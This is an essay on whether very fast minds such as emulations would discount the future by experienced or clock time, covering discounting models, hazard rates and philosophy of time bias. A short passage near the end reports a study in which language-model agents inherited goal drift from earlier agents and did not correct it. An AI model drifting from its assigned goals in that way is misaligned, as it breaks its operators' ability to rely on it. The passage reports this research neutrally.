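# Whether fast minds discount the future by experienced time or by clock time, and whether speed would make them impatient

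## Discounting and minds that run fast

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. A person discounts when they take £90 today over £100 next year, and a government discounts when it weighs the cost of a flood barrier now against the floods it will prevent in forty years. Any discounting rule needs a measure of delay. The choice of measure hardly matters among humans, since everyone experiences a month at roughly the same pace, but it could matter a great deal for a mind running on a computer. If such a mind thought a thousand times faster than a person, a benefit due in one calendar month would arrive after about eighty years' worth of thinking. Whether the mind would discount by clock time or experienced time, and whether speed would make it impatient, depends first on what discounting is.

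### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The usual model goes back to 1937, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed weighting each future benefit by a factor that shrinks at a constant rate. Economists took the idea up almost at once, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, although Samuelson thought the assumption arbitrary. In its continuous form, a benefit at delay t gets the weight

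e^(−rt)

where r is the discount rate, the rate at which the weight falls as the benefit moves further into the future. At 3% a year, a benefit keeps 97% of its weight at a delay of one year, 74% at ten years and 5% at a century.

A discount rate is easier to picture as a half-life, the delay after which a benefit counts for half as much. Setting e^(−rt) equal to one half gives t = ln 2 / r, which at 3% a year is 0.693 / 0.03, or about 23 years. After about 46 years, the benefit counts for a quarter as much.

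People's stated choices tend to follow a different curve. Richard Thaler, in a 1981 experiment that Frederick and colleagues describe, asked how much money people would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which work out at annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A constant rate would have produced the same figure three times. Psychologists fit answers like these with hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. A common version of the weight is

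1/(1 + κt)

where κ (kappa) sets the steepness. Value halves at a delay of 1/κ, but it does not halve again until 3/κ, or a third time until 7/κ.

The evidence for this curve is better at short delays than at long ones. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, discount rates no longer fell as the horizon grew. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted less over 24 months treated as a single interval than in total over the same period split into three eight-month parts. The rate was about the same in each part, so some of the apparent curvature may come from how people divide up an interval.

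The two curves differ most sharply when someone reconsiders an old plan. Take a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day, who must choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0, she values the $100 at 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 at 110/7.2, or $15.28, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 25, she values each at exactly $50. After that she values the smaller sum more, although only the date has changed. On day 30, she takes the $100 because the $110 due the next day is worth only $91.67 to her.

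This cannot happen to an exponential discounter. The weight on day 31 relative to day 30 is e^(−31r)/e^(−30r) = e^(−r). The thirty days cancel, so the relative weight depends only on the gap between the two dates, which stays the same as they approach. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight depends on distance from the present, a person who keeps re-examining a plan is sure to confirm it only when the weight falls at a constant proportional rate. In Strotz's example, someone dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 has to give the two years the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956.

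This assumes, though, that the person uses the same curve at every date. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who discounts at one constant rate this year and a different constant rate next year can break plans too. Conversely, Callender (2021) argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that a person whose choices look hyperbolic on a single day may still keep every plan, provided their preferences depend on the calendar date as well as on the delay.

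Callender also separates the shape of a discount curve from its steepness. An exponential discounter with a high enough rate can spend a fortune in one weekend without departing from its plan. So an observer could not infer how steeply a mind discounts the future from a proof that it is consistent.

### What goes into a discount rate

A single discount rate can combine several reasons for caring less about later benefits. One of them is pure time preference (δ), which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. It is the discounting that would remain if the benefit were certain, its recipient were no richer when it came, and waiting for it meant giving up nothing else.

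HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), part of the British finance ministry's rules for comparing the costs and benefits of public projects, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year. Only half a percentage point of that is pure time preference. Another point covers the risk of catastrophe. The remaining two points are a wealth effect, because the ministry assumes that people will consume about 2% more each year and that people who already have more gain less from an extra pound. At the full rate, a benefit's value halves if it is delayed by about 20 years, whereas on pure time preference alone this would take 139 years.

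Risk can be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of losing either the benefit or the mind waiting for it. A constant hazard rate h gives a survival chance of e^(−ht) after time t. This has the same form as pure time preference, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart. John Rae, who began the study of the subject in 1834, remarked that sailors and soldiers spend extravagantly and attributed this to the danger of their occupations.

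Waiting also has an opportunity cost, which is what the mind could have gained elsewhere in the meantime. Anyone who can invest at 2% has a reason to prefer £100 now to £100 next year, even with no pure time preference. Some economists would set the public discount rate from the returns open to private investors. In their independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) preferred to start from social welfare and used market yields as a cross-check. They recommended cutting the overall rate to 3% but leaving pure time preference at 0.5%, while acknowledging that on some views of welfare it should be zero.

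Callender doubts that we can always separate pure time preference from other reasons to discount the future. A creature that ages and knows it will die has reasons to discount that are hard to distinguish from the passage of time itself. That seems a fair worry about humans, but the separation is still worth attempting for fast minds, because the parts of their discounting may not all depend on the same measure of time. The risk of an earthquake, for example, depends on clock time, however quickly the minds it threatens can think.

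### Speed-up and the two clocks

The best-known picture of a fast mind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's simplest example of "speed superintelligence" is an emulation, a human mind run as a computer model of a particular brain, on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. If a human friend dropped a teacup, the ten-thousand-fold mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (Bostrom is being generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which at that speed comes to an hour and a quarter.)

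These examples involve two measures of time. Wall-clock time is what ordinary physical clocks measure. Subjective time is the amount of thought or experience a mind goes through, measured by how long a human at normal speed would need for it. The speed-up, k, is the number of subjective seconds per wall-clock second, so a human has k = 1. The term "subjective" is slightly misleading, since a mind could accumulate a lot of subjective time by thinking without feeling anything.

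The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the other standard picture in far more detail. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", most of which run at about 1,000 times human speed. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably up to a factor of a million. The blog post *Researcher returns diminish* therefore argues that researchers at a million times human speed would not be cheap, since each would cost at least a million times as much as an em at human speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson gave an em a useful career of perhaps a subjective century and guessed that the whole era might last a year or two. At k = 1,000, that career would last about five weeks of clock time, and the era would last one or two thousand subjective years for ems running at that speed.

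Minds can also run slower than humans. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports that Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations is a tenth of a billionth of human speed. At that speed, a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

| Speed-up (k) | One wall-clock hour | A 30-day physical wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a human) | 1 hour | 30 days |
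| 10 | 10 hours | 300 days |
| 1,000 | about 6 weeks | about 82 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 82,000 years |

A physical wait is a delay set by the outside world that faster thought does not shorten, such as waiting for a crop to ripen, a cargo ship to cross an ocean, or a court date to arrive. Most tasks mix thinking with waiting. The reading-group page *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. That is right for reading and judging sources, but a website that takes two seconds to load still takes two seconds, which would feel like twenty to this person. As k grows, thinking takes up less calendar time, and physical waits account for most of the time a task takes. Hanson expects ems at the typical speed to find even a trip across town very slow, and an hour's journey would feel like six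 weeks to one of them.

### Thirty days or 30k days

A mind that runs k times as fast as a human mind could discount a benefit 30 clock days away as if the delay were 30 days, or as if it were the 30 × k days the mind would experience. At k = 1,000, the delay would count as a month by clock time or about 82 years by experienced time.

Discounting by experienced time and discounting by clock time both depend on the delay from the present. The calendar date can also matter for separate reasons. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on a particular day in September because it is one's birthday. A mind that discounts by clock time measures how many ordinary days away the birthday is, and may also value the day because it is a birthday.

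The mathematics of discounting does not settle whether fast minds discount by experienced time or clock time. Callender notes that the exponential model fixes no unit of time, and any rate on one clock has an exact translation on the other. For a mind at k = 1,000, halving the weight of a benefit every 23 wall-clock years is the same as halving it every 23,000 subjective years. The question is therefore meaningful only as one about what stays the same when a mind's speed changes. Suppose a person whose half-life of value is 23 years becomes an emulation running at k = 1,000. If the half-life stays at 23 wall-clock years, a benefit 30 days away keeps 99.8% of its weight. If it stays at 23 subjective years, which pass in eight and a half days, the same benefit keeps about 8.5%.

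Whether the second mind is "impatient" depends on which of at least three meanings the word is given. Economists generally mean a steep discount rate; HM Treasury describes pure time preference as society's "impatience". In ordinary speech the word often means finding it unpleasant to wait. Nineteenth-century economists thought this feeling explained discounting, and Nassau Senior wrote in 1836 that seeking distant results is among "the most painful exertions of the human will". The word can also mean acting before thinking enough, or when waiting a little longer would have brought a better result.

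Discounting, haste and dislike of waiting are easily confused. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, children could have a larger reward if they waited for the experimenter to come back. Those who gave up early need not have been steep discounters, because, as Callender points out, the children did not know how long the wait would be, and it is often reasonable to stop waiting under that kind of uncertainty. Haste is even harder to judge from outside when the mind is fast. An emulation at k = 1,000 that answers a question after one second has had nearly seventeen minutes to consider it. The same emulation might find a 30-day wait miserable, since it would experience 82 years, and still give the benefit at the end almost its full weight.

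## The case for discounting by experienced time, and what it leaves out

### Interest rates that seem smaller

The idea that speed would make a mind less interested in the future appears in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy* published more than twenty years before Hanson's book on ems. Hanson listed ways the world would seem sluggish to a sped-up upload. Computers would seem slower, communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger, and settling space would look more forbidding. Interest rates would also "seem smaller", which would make investing less attractive "for a given set of values".

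Money invested at 5% per wall-clock year doubles in about 14 years. The same article describes an upload with a body 7 mm tall that runs at about 260 times human speed. For that upload, the doubling takes about 3,600 subjective years, and the money earns 0.02% per subjective year.

The rest depends on what it means to hold the upload's values fixed. Hanson's conclusion follows if the upload cares as much as before about a benefit one year of experience away. Someone with a pure time preference of 0.5% a year, the British Treasury's figure, gains from saving at 5% but not at 0.02%. Ignoring risk and growing wealth, saving stops being worthwhile at ten times human speed, where the 5% has shrunk to 0.5% per subjective year. (Hanson adds that market rates might rise with the speed of uploads, which would make saving somewhat more worthwhile.) But if the upload's values stay fixed per calendar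 year, it still compares 5% with 0.5%, however long the wait feels. Hanson gives no argument for fixing values per year of experience instead.

Hanson's later blog post *Long Views Are Coming*, about how to get organisations to plan for the distant future, may rest on the same assumption. Hanson suggests that in an economy of emulations, slower ems could control the long-term choices because they "would naturally have longer term views". This follows if ems discount by experienced time. If an em running at a hundredth of human speed halves the value of a benefit for every 23 subjective years of delay, it halves that value for every 2,300 calendar years.

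Slow ems might also take long views because they would live to see how their plans turn out. An em that lasts a subjective century at a hundredth of human speed lives for 10,000 calendar years. Hanson is wary of relying on long life alone, since even immortals can put the short run first. The post attributes much short-sightedness to weak incentives. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan may retire comfortably before anyone finds out that it was bad.

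### Which clock the frozen should use

Participants in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, addressed the choice of clock more directly. They were discussing cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. One view was that saving a few people for billions of years sounds much better than saving thousands from measles for a few decades each. Someone replied that at a discount rate of 1% a year, saving the thousands would probably be worth more. Someone then asked whether the 1% applied to clock time or subjective time. If it applied to clock time, running the revived minds on faster hardware would avoid most of the loss from discounting.

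As a rough illustration, suppose the discount rate is 1% a year. An endless life at human speed is then worth 1/0.01, or 100, undiscounted years, and fifty more years for a measles patient are worth about 39. If the 1% is per subjective year, the endless life is worth 100 years at any speed, less than fifty more years for each of three measles patients. If the 1% is per wall-clock year, a mind at k = 1,000 has a thousand years of experience in each calendar year, so its endless life is worth 100,000 years. Ignoring the time before revival, one frozen person would then count for as much as about 2,500 measles patients.

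The answer was to discount by subjective time. Someone who spends 1,000 years frozen then loses nothing by the delay, because they experience none of it. Discounting at 1% per wall-clock year would instead divide the value of revival by about 22,000. Subjective discounting resumes when the person wakes, so at the same 1% rate, after 72 years of ordinary life the next year counts about half as much as the first. If the person then becomes an upload, discounting continues in the years the upload experiences. The reason was psychological, since people discount future experience and moving a mind to faster hardware does not obviously change that.

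The argument is stronger for emulations. An emulation is a program, and a program that receives the same inputs at the same steps makes the same choices on a fast computer as on a slow one. Suppose an emulation lives entirely in a virtual house, where the kettle and the neighbours speed up with it. If it would wait ten subjective minutes for a better cup of tea at k = 1, it will also wait ten subjective minutes at k = 1,000, although they now pass in 0.6 seconds. So its discounting of everything inside the house has to follow experienced time. The argument weakens when the emulation receives information from the outside world, because its inputs then vary with its speed. It can read a calendar, learn how fast it is running, and decide to discount a delivery due next month by one month of clock time rather than by the much longer wait it will experience.

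Not everyone in the cryonics discussion accepted discounting by subjective time. One participant suspected that people count clock time, and that this explains why so few care about being revived in a distant century. Their indifference is weak evidence for this, since they may doubt that revival will work. Another objection was that some discounting comes from unpredictability, which does not depend on how fast a mind runs. A million years in a freezer calls for a large discount even if the sleeper experiences nothing, because the freezing plant or the civilisation around it may not last.

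### What speed does to the two curves

Leave unpredictability aside for a moment, and suppose that pure time preference δ stays fixed per subjective year. A mind lives through kt subjective years in t wall-clock years, so a benefit at that delay gets the weight

e^(−δkt)

The wall-clock discount rate is therefore kδ, and the half-life of value is k times shorter. For a mind with δ = 3% per subjective year:

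| Speed-up (k) | Wall-clock rate (kδ) | Half-life of value | Weight of a benefit one day away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 a year | 23 years | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.3 a year | 2.3 years | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 30 a year | 8.4 days | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 a year | 12 minutes | effectively zero |

In the continuous formula, a rate of 30 a year means that the weight halves about 43 times in a year, not that something loses 3,000% of its value. The mind in the last row, which runs at a million times human speed, would take a penny now over any fortune offered tomorrow.

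Such extreme results depend on the exponential curve. A hyperbolic discounter that counts experienced time gives a benefit the weight

1/(1 + κkt)

and speed affects it in a different way. Take two equal benefits at wall-clock delays t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the longer. The weight of the later one relative to the earlier one is

(1 + κkt₁)/(1 + κkt₂)

As k grows, the 1s become negligible, κk cancels, and the ratio approaches t₁/t₂, so beyond a certain speed, further acceleration makes almost no difference. The next table shows the weight of a benefit two wall-clock years away relative to the same benefit one year away. Both rates are 3% per subjective year (δ = κ = 0.03), so the two curves start equally steep.

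| Speed-up (k) | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.571 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.508 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.500 |

At k = 1,000, the exponential discounter would wait the extra year only if the later benefit were about ten trillion times as large. The hyperbolic discounter would wait for a benefit twice as large, even at k = 1,000,000.

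There is no such limit when one of the benefits is available immediately. Compared with the same benefit now, a benefit one year away keeps 97% of its weight for the hyperbolic discounter at k = 1 but only 3% at k = 1,000, and the weight keeps falling towards zero as k rises. A fast hyperbolic mind would therefore be fairly patient when choosing between distant rewards but very impatient when one is immediate, which can lead it to abandon its plans. For example, suppose a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.03 can have a small reward in one year or one three times as large in two years. At human speed, it plans to wait for the larger reward and does so. At k = 1,000, it also plans to wait, but it switches to the smaller reward about 170 days before that reward arrives.

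Nobody has measured a discount curve over delays close to this long. The longest delay in Thaler's experiment was ten years, which a mind at k = 1,000 experiences in less than four days of clock time. The limit t₁/t₂ follows from the hyperbolic formula, but a humanlike mind might not discount by that formula over subjective millennia.

### Lifetime and planning horizon

A different objection came up on LessWrong in response to Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post from around 2011 about minds running a million times faster than ours. Such minds would live through a subjective year about every thirty seconds, and reaching a distant website would take them a subjective day or two. Cannell concluded that they would have little reason to expand into space, and several readers took this to mean that they would be too impatient.

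One reader argued against the idea that a superintelligence able to do a century of thinking in a day would care as little about tomorrow as people do about the next century. The reader thought a machine's natural discount rate depends more on its expected lifetime (how long it expects to go on receiving anything it values) and its planning horizon (the point beyond which its forecasts are no better than guesses).

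Cannell replied that the post was not meant to tie the discount rate to subjective time. Cannell tended to agree that the rate depends on expected lifetime for most agents, but found it difficult to show why this should always be true. The post's main argument against expansion was economic, namely that a starship ties up resources that would earn more elsewhere. Cannell also noted that fast thought lowers the subjective return on better computer chips just as much as the return on starships. That seems right, because dividing every return by the same k doesn't change which investment is best.

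Another reader granted that thinking a million times faster would make someone very impatient, but thought that living a million times longer would probably make up for it. That depends on what limits the mind's life. Suppose a mind at k = 1,000,000 expects its hardware to last 80 calendar years. A month's wait then takes up 1/960 of its remaining life, the same share as for a person with 80 years left. If the mind instead wears out after 80 subjective years, it has 42 minutes of clock time left, and anything due next month is worthless to it unless someone else will benefit. So appealing to expected lifetime does not by itself favour clock time, because lifetimes and planning horizons can each be fixed in either clock time or subjective time.

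### One rate with three parts

Both sides can be right about different parts of the discount rate. Let δ be pure time preference, as before, and let μ (mu) be the hazard rate from losses that run on the mind's own clock, such as mental wear, gradual changes in its values, or errors that it makes at each step of its thinking. Both are per subjective year. Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate from losses on the world's clock, such as shutdown, hardware failure or war, per wall-clock year. The chance of escaping the first kind of loss over t wall-clock years is e^(−μkt), and the chance of escaping the second kind is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, we can multiply these chances by the weight from pure time preference, e^(−δkt), which means adding the exponents:

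wall-clock discount rate = kδ + kμ + λ

Suppose that μ = 0.001 and λ = 0.02, and compare a mind without pure time preference with one that has δ = 0.01.

| Mind | kδ | kμ | λ | Total per wall-clock year | Half-life of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, δ = 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 33 years |
| k = 1, δ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.031 | 22 years |
| k = 1,000, δ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 248 days |
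| k = 1,000, δ = 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 11.02 | 23 days |

The mind with δ = 0 is indifferent to delay as such (whether a rational mind should be is disputed), but speeding it up a thousandfold still raises its wall-clock discount rate almost fiftyfold. All of the increase comes from μ, the risk from the mind's own wear. At human speed, the risk from the outside world is twenty times the risk from wear, so the two become equal at k = 20. If μ were also zero, the total rate would stay at 0.02 at any speed.

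Dividing the total by k gives the rate per subjective year, δ + μ + λ/k. For the mind with δ = 0, this falls from 0.021 at human speed to 0.00102 at k = 1,000. At that speed, the mind is less willing to wait a calendar month than it was at human speed, but much more willing to wait a subjective month. Whether speed has made it impatient therefore depends on whether the wait is measured in calendar or subjective time.

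Economists often count hazards as part of discounting; Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an essay on interest rates and advanced AI, include the probability of death. One participant in the cryonics discussion preferred to handle such risks separately, because a risk of death does not give a steady discount rate. That is a reasonable worry when hazards change over time. The weight is then

e^(−δkt − M(kt) − Λ(t))

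where M adds up the hazard over the subjective time that passes and Λ adds up the hazard over the wall-clock time. The split between the clocks survives, but no single number describes the mind's discounting.

Another limit is that the hazards apply only to benefits that depend on the mind surviving with its aims intact. If an em plants an oak for other people to enjoy, the tree has to survive, but the em's own mental wear doesn't matter. The k in kμ is the speed at which the mind thinks while it waits, so a mind that stays idle until the delivery arrives adds little wear. The sum also omits the opportunity cost of waiting, on which Cannell's economic argument rests, and the effect of growing richer.

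### Losses on the mind's own clock

A μ of 0.001 corresponds to an average life of 1,000 subjective years. This is roughly in line with Hanson's old guess that uploads might go crazy in some unknown way, or become less and less able to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Nobody has data on this, since no human mind has lasted that long.

If Hanson is right, the hazard would probably not be constant. An upload might be safe for its first 300 subjective years and deteriorate after that. At k = 1,000, those 300 years last less than four months, so the upload would barely discount a benefit due next month but might disregard one due in two years. Hanson envisages saving copies of uploads before they reach some critical subjective age, so that training them is not wasted. Restoring such a copy would reverse the deterioration and any change in the upload's values, but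 the upload would lose everything it had learned since the copy was made.

Some losses can follow either experienced time or clock time, depending on the task. In the economy that Hanson later described, most ems are temporary copies that are deleted after they finish a short task. If the task is a subjective week of checking contracts, an em at k = 1,000 has about ten minutes of clock time before deletion. An em assigned to receive a cargo ship lasts until the ship arrives, whatever the em's speed.

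Errors have been measured in AI agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared agents' success on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, with the time that people needed for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results roughly fit a very simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, which Ord notes is in human working time rather than clock time, and human working time is more or less what subjective time measures.

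The best agent in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. If its failure rate is constant, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of that length and a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. Faster hardware would not improve these odds. At k = 1,000, the agent would reach the 50% point after about 3.5 seconds of clock time. This half-life corresponds to a μ of roughly 6,000 per subjective year, which makes 0.001 look far too optimistic. But the agent loses only one attempt at a task, which someone can usually restart, and the length of task that leading agents could manage was doubling every seven months.

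The people in the same data held up better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that implies about 6% success at twelve hours, but the actual figure was over 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the pattern may come from mixing people of different ability. The human results are probably the better guide for an emulation, because it starts out with a particular person's working habits.

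Ord has since changed position on AI agents, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that their failure rates probably fall during a task as well. If the same were true of fast minds, those that had already lasted a long time would face less risk from waiting longer. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot establish that failure rates fall during a task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per minute and the other half 20%. At the start, the average risk is 11%. After twenty minutes, nearly all the attempts still going are on the easier tasks, and the average has dropped to about 2.5%, although the risk has not changed in any single task.

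To get around the problem, Zhao looked at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls as the work goes on, two successes are harder than one double-length task, because the second run repeats the risky early stage. In METR's data, two successes by the leading models were typically only as hard as one task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that their failure rates rise during a task.

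The result depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, including that a long task is like a short one carried on for longer. Zhao's more careful test compares runs from different batches. In the older of METR's two data releases, it gave evidence against a constant or falling rate for the five leading models. In the newer release, it did so for three of the five leading models that could be tested this way, but a separate check using only tasks with directly measured human times showed no clear effect in any of the ten leading models. Zhao explains a rising rate by suggesting either that errors compound or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. A constant μ is therefore a tolerable first guess for errors, but it may understate the risk of errors in long stretches of work.

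Changes in values may behave differently. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent language-model agents that were told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. The agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long exchanges with language models levelled off, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

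A loss that levels off leads to less discounting of the distant future than a constant hazard does. If drift removed a fifth of what a mind now values and then leveled off, the weight of distant benefits would fall to 80% and stay there. A faster mind would reach 80% sooner but would discount no further. But these experiments cover only single tasks and conversations, which are far shorter than a subjective century.

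### Losses on the world's clock

Suppose the operators of a data centre shut down 2% of its minds each year. For a mind at human speed, that is a 2% risk per year of life. For a mind at k = 1,000, it is 0.002% per subjective year, and the mind can expect to do 50,000 subjective years of thinking before the operators shut it down. If this were the only danger it faced, the mind could think for a very long time before acting.

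The world's clock may speed up too, however. Earthquakes and corrosion keep to the calendar, but wars, takeovers and shutdowns follow from decisions, and decisions come sooner if those who make them think faster. We can split λ into a physical part, λ₀, and a part that depends on the speed K of the surrounding minds:

λ = λ₀ + Kν

where ν (nu) is the risk that these other minds create in each of their own subjective years. Let the 0.02 consist of 0.01 from physical accidents and 0.01 from the decisions of people at normal speed. If everyone else then speeds up a thousandfold, λ rises to 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.01, or 10.01. A mind at k = 1,000 with μ = 0.001 and no pure time preference now has a total rate of 11.01 per wall-clock year. That is almost the same as the 11.02 of the mind with δ = 0.01 in a slow world, so an observer could easily mistake caution for impatience. Measured in its own years,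 the mind faces a risk from outside of about 1%, half the 2% that a person living among people faces, because physical accidents have almost no time to happen in one of its years.

This is an upper limit, because many dangerous decisions require slow physical steps before they can cause harm. An army of fast minds still has to build missiles and move them. Economic growth gives some idea of how much less the world might speed up than the minds in it. Hanson describes an em era in which the economy doubles in less than a month, compared with roughly fifteen years today. If skills and investments become obsolete at the pace of growth, the risk of obsolescence would rise about 180-fold or more, while the typical em would run 1,000 times faster than a human.

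The planning horizon in the reply to Cannell shifts for the same reason. A fast mind surrounded by humans can predict that a parliament will not pass a law before Friday, and it may have subjective years to prepare. If the members of the parliament also run at k = 1,000, they can debate for subjective years before Friday, and the prediction becomes unreliable. If the mind cannot tell which of its actions would lead to benefits after Friday, it has no reason to let those benefits influence what it does today, even if it values them no less.

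## Whether experienced time should count in a rational choice

The hazard rates μ and λ are facts about the world, which a mind can estimate well or badly. Pure time preference is an attitude, so we can also ask whether a mind ought to have it. If a rational mind has none, the term kδ is zero at every speed, and the choice between experienced time and clock time doesn't affect this part of discounting.

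### Whether pure time preference is a mistake

Many philosophers have thought it irrational to care less about an experience merely because it comes later. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares people who favour near pleasures to people who misjudge the size of things because they are close. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, wrote that the "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment's experience than another's. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination.

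Meghan Sullivan's book *Time Biases* (2018) argues that a rational person's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give us no reason to prefer one thing to another. Sullivan thinks the date of a pleasure is arbitrary in this sense. If so, then other things being equal, an em should be indifferent between a concert tonight and an equally good one in 30 days, whether it thinks of the gap as 30 days or 82 years.

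In the survey *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) points out that the argument works only if we reject several popular views about desire. Followers of David Hume hold that basic preferences need no reasons, although they can be inconsistent or rest on false beliefs. On a milder view, some preferences have no reasons for or against them and are permissible by default. Desires may also create reasons. If getting what we want is good for us, someone who wants their pleasures soon has a reason to prefer them soon.

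These defences also permit many other preferences. Podgorski imagines a man, Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. If near bias (preferring good things sooner and bad things later) needs no justification, then neither does Garfield's preference or a fast mind's choice of clock. Someone who defends pure time preference in this way has no grounds for telling a fast mind whether to discount by calendar days, experienced days or the number of full moons.

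A demand for consistency does not settle whether a rational mind should discount by experienced time or by clock time. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that the discount for a delay should depend on the length of the delay and not on today's date. Podgorski is unconvinced, since people's other preferences change over time without anyone calling the change irrational. Even if Ahmed is right, the delay has to be measured in either experienced time or clock time, and a mind that changes speed cannot meet his requirement on both measures.

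Suppose an em runs at human speed until 1 June and at k = 1,000 after that, and it can have £100 on 1 July or £150 on 31 July. If it discounts at 3% per subjective year, the £150 is worth less than £13 on 1 July, so it chooses the £100. It would make the same choice in January if it knew about the speed-up. If it discounts at 3% per wall-clock year, it chooses the £150 both in January and after the speed-up. The em changes its mind only if the speed-up surprises it or it switches clocks. Consistency is therefore a reason to keep using the same clock, but it doesn't favour either one.

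One unusual argument for preferring earlier benefits favors clock time. Saad (2023), in *The Sooner the Better*, starts from the "growing block" theory, on which past and present events exist but future ones do not. If time is finite, a good event that happens earlier will have existed for longer by the end of time, and Saad thinks this may make it more valuable. That duration would be measured in clock time, however fast anyone was thinking. But Saad says the argument comes nowhere near justifying a discount rate. Podgorski rejects it altogether, because the amount of pleasure in an experience doesn't increase after the experience is over.

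### Caring less about a later self

Derek Parfit offered a different reason for caring less about one's own future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connect a person to their later selves to varying degrees. You will share nearly all of them with the person you will be tomorrow, but perhaps rather few with the person you will be in fifty years. If these connections are what make it rational to care about your own future, it may be rational to care less about a later self with whom you share fewer of them.

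Calendar time alone does not weaken these connections. People lose them by living through things, forgetting, and changing their minds. So, as in the cryonics discussion, a mind frozen for 1,000 years loses nothing by the delay, this time because it wakes with the memories and plans of its last evening. But if a mind lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year and loses 1% of its remaining connections in each subjective year, it has less than 0.005% of them left at the end of the calendar year, compared with 99% for a person at normal speed.

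The connections probably don't all fade at the same rate, and Ahmed has used this to argue that they cannot justify exponential discounting. Suppose half of a mind's connections fade at 10% per subjective year and the other half at 0.1%. The overall rate starts at about 5% but falls below 0.2% within fifty subjective years, because nearly all the fast-fading connections have gone by then. After 1,000 subjective years, 18% of the original connections remain, whereas a constant 5% rate would leave practically none. On Parfit's view, a fast mind with a durable core of memories and values could therefore still have good reason to care about next year.

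This discount follows psychological change, which subjective time measures only roughly. Podgorski gives the example of a student who is about to go through a phase of extreme socialism before returning to their old views. The student is more closely connected to the self after the phase than to the self in the middle of it. Ems could be much more extreme cases, since one that lives for 500 subjective years and then restores a copy saved on the first day ends up closer to its original self than it was at any time in between. An em that edits its own values might cut most of its connections to its earlier self in a second. The discount could also count the same change twice, because the hazard rate μ already includes changes in values that would stop a mind from pursuing its present aims.

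It is less clear that weak connections justify discounting at all. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher who thinks they do, imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill them within five years. A cure would give them about sixty more years and a better life overall, but it would erase their memories and transform their character. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that taking the cure would be rational. Podgorski thinks most people would take it, and attributes any reluctance to the patient's present aims. The patient has projects and people they love, and the person who wakes up after the cure will not continue those projects or relationships.

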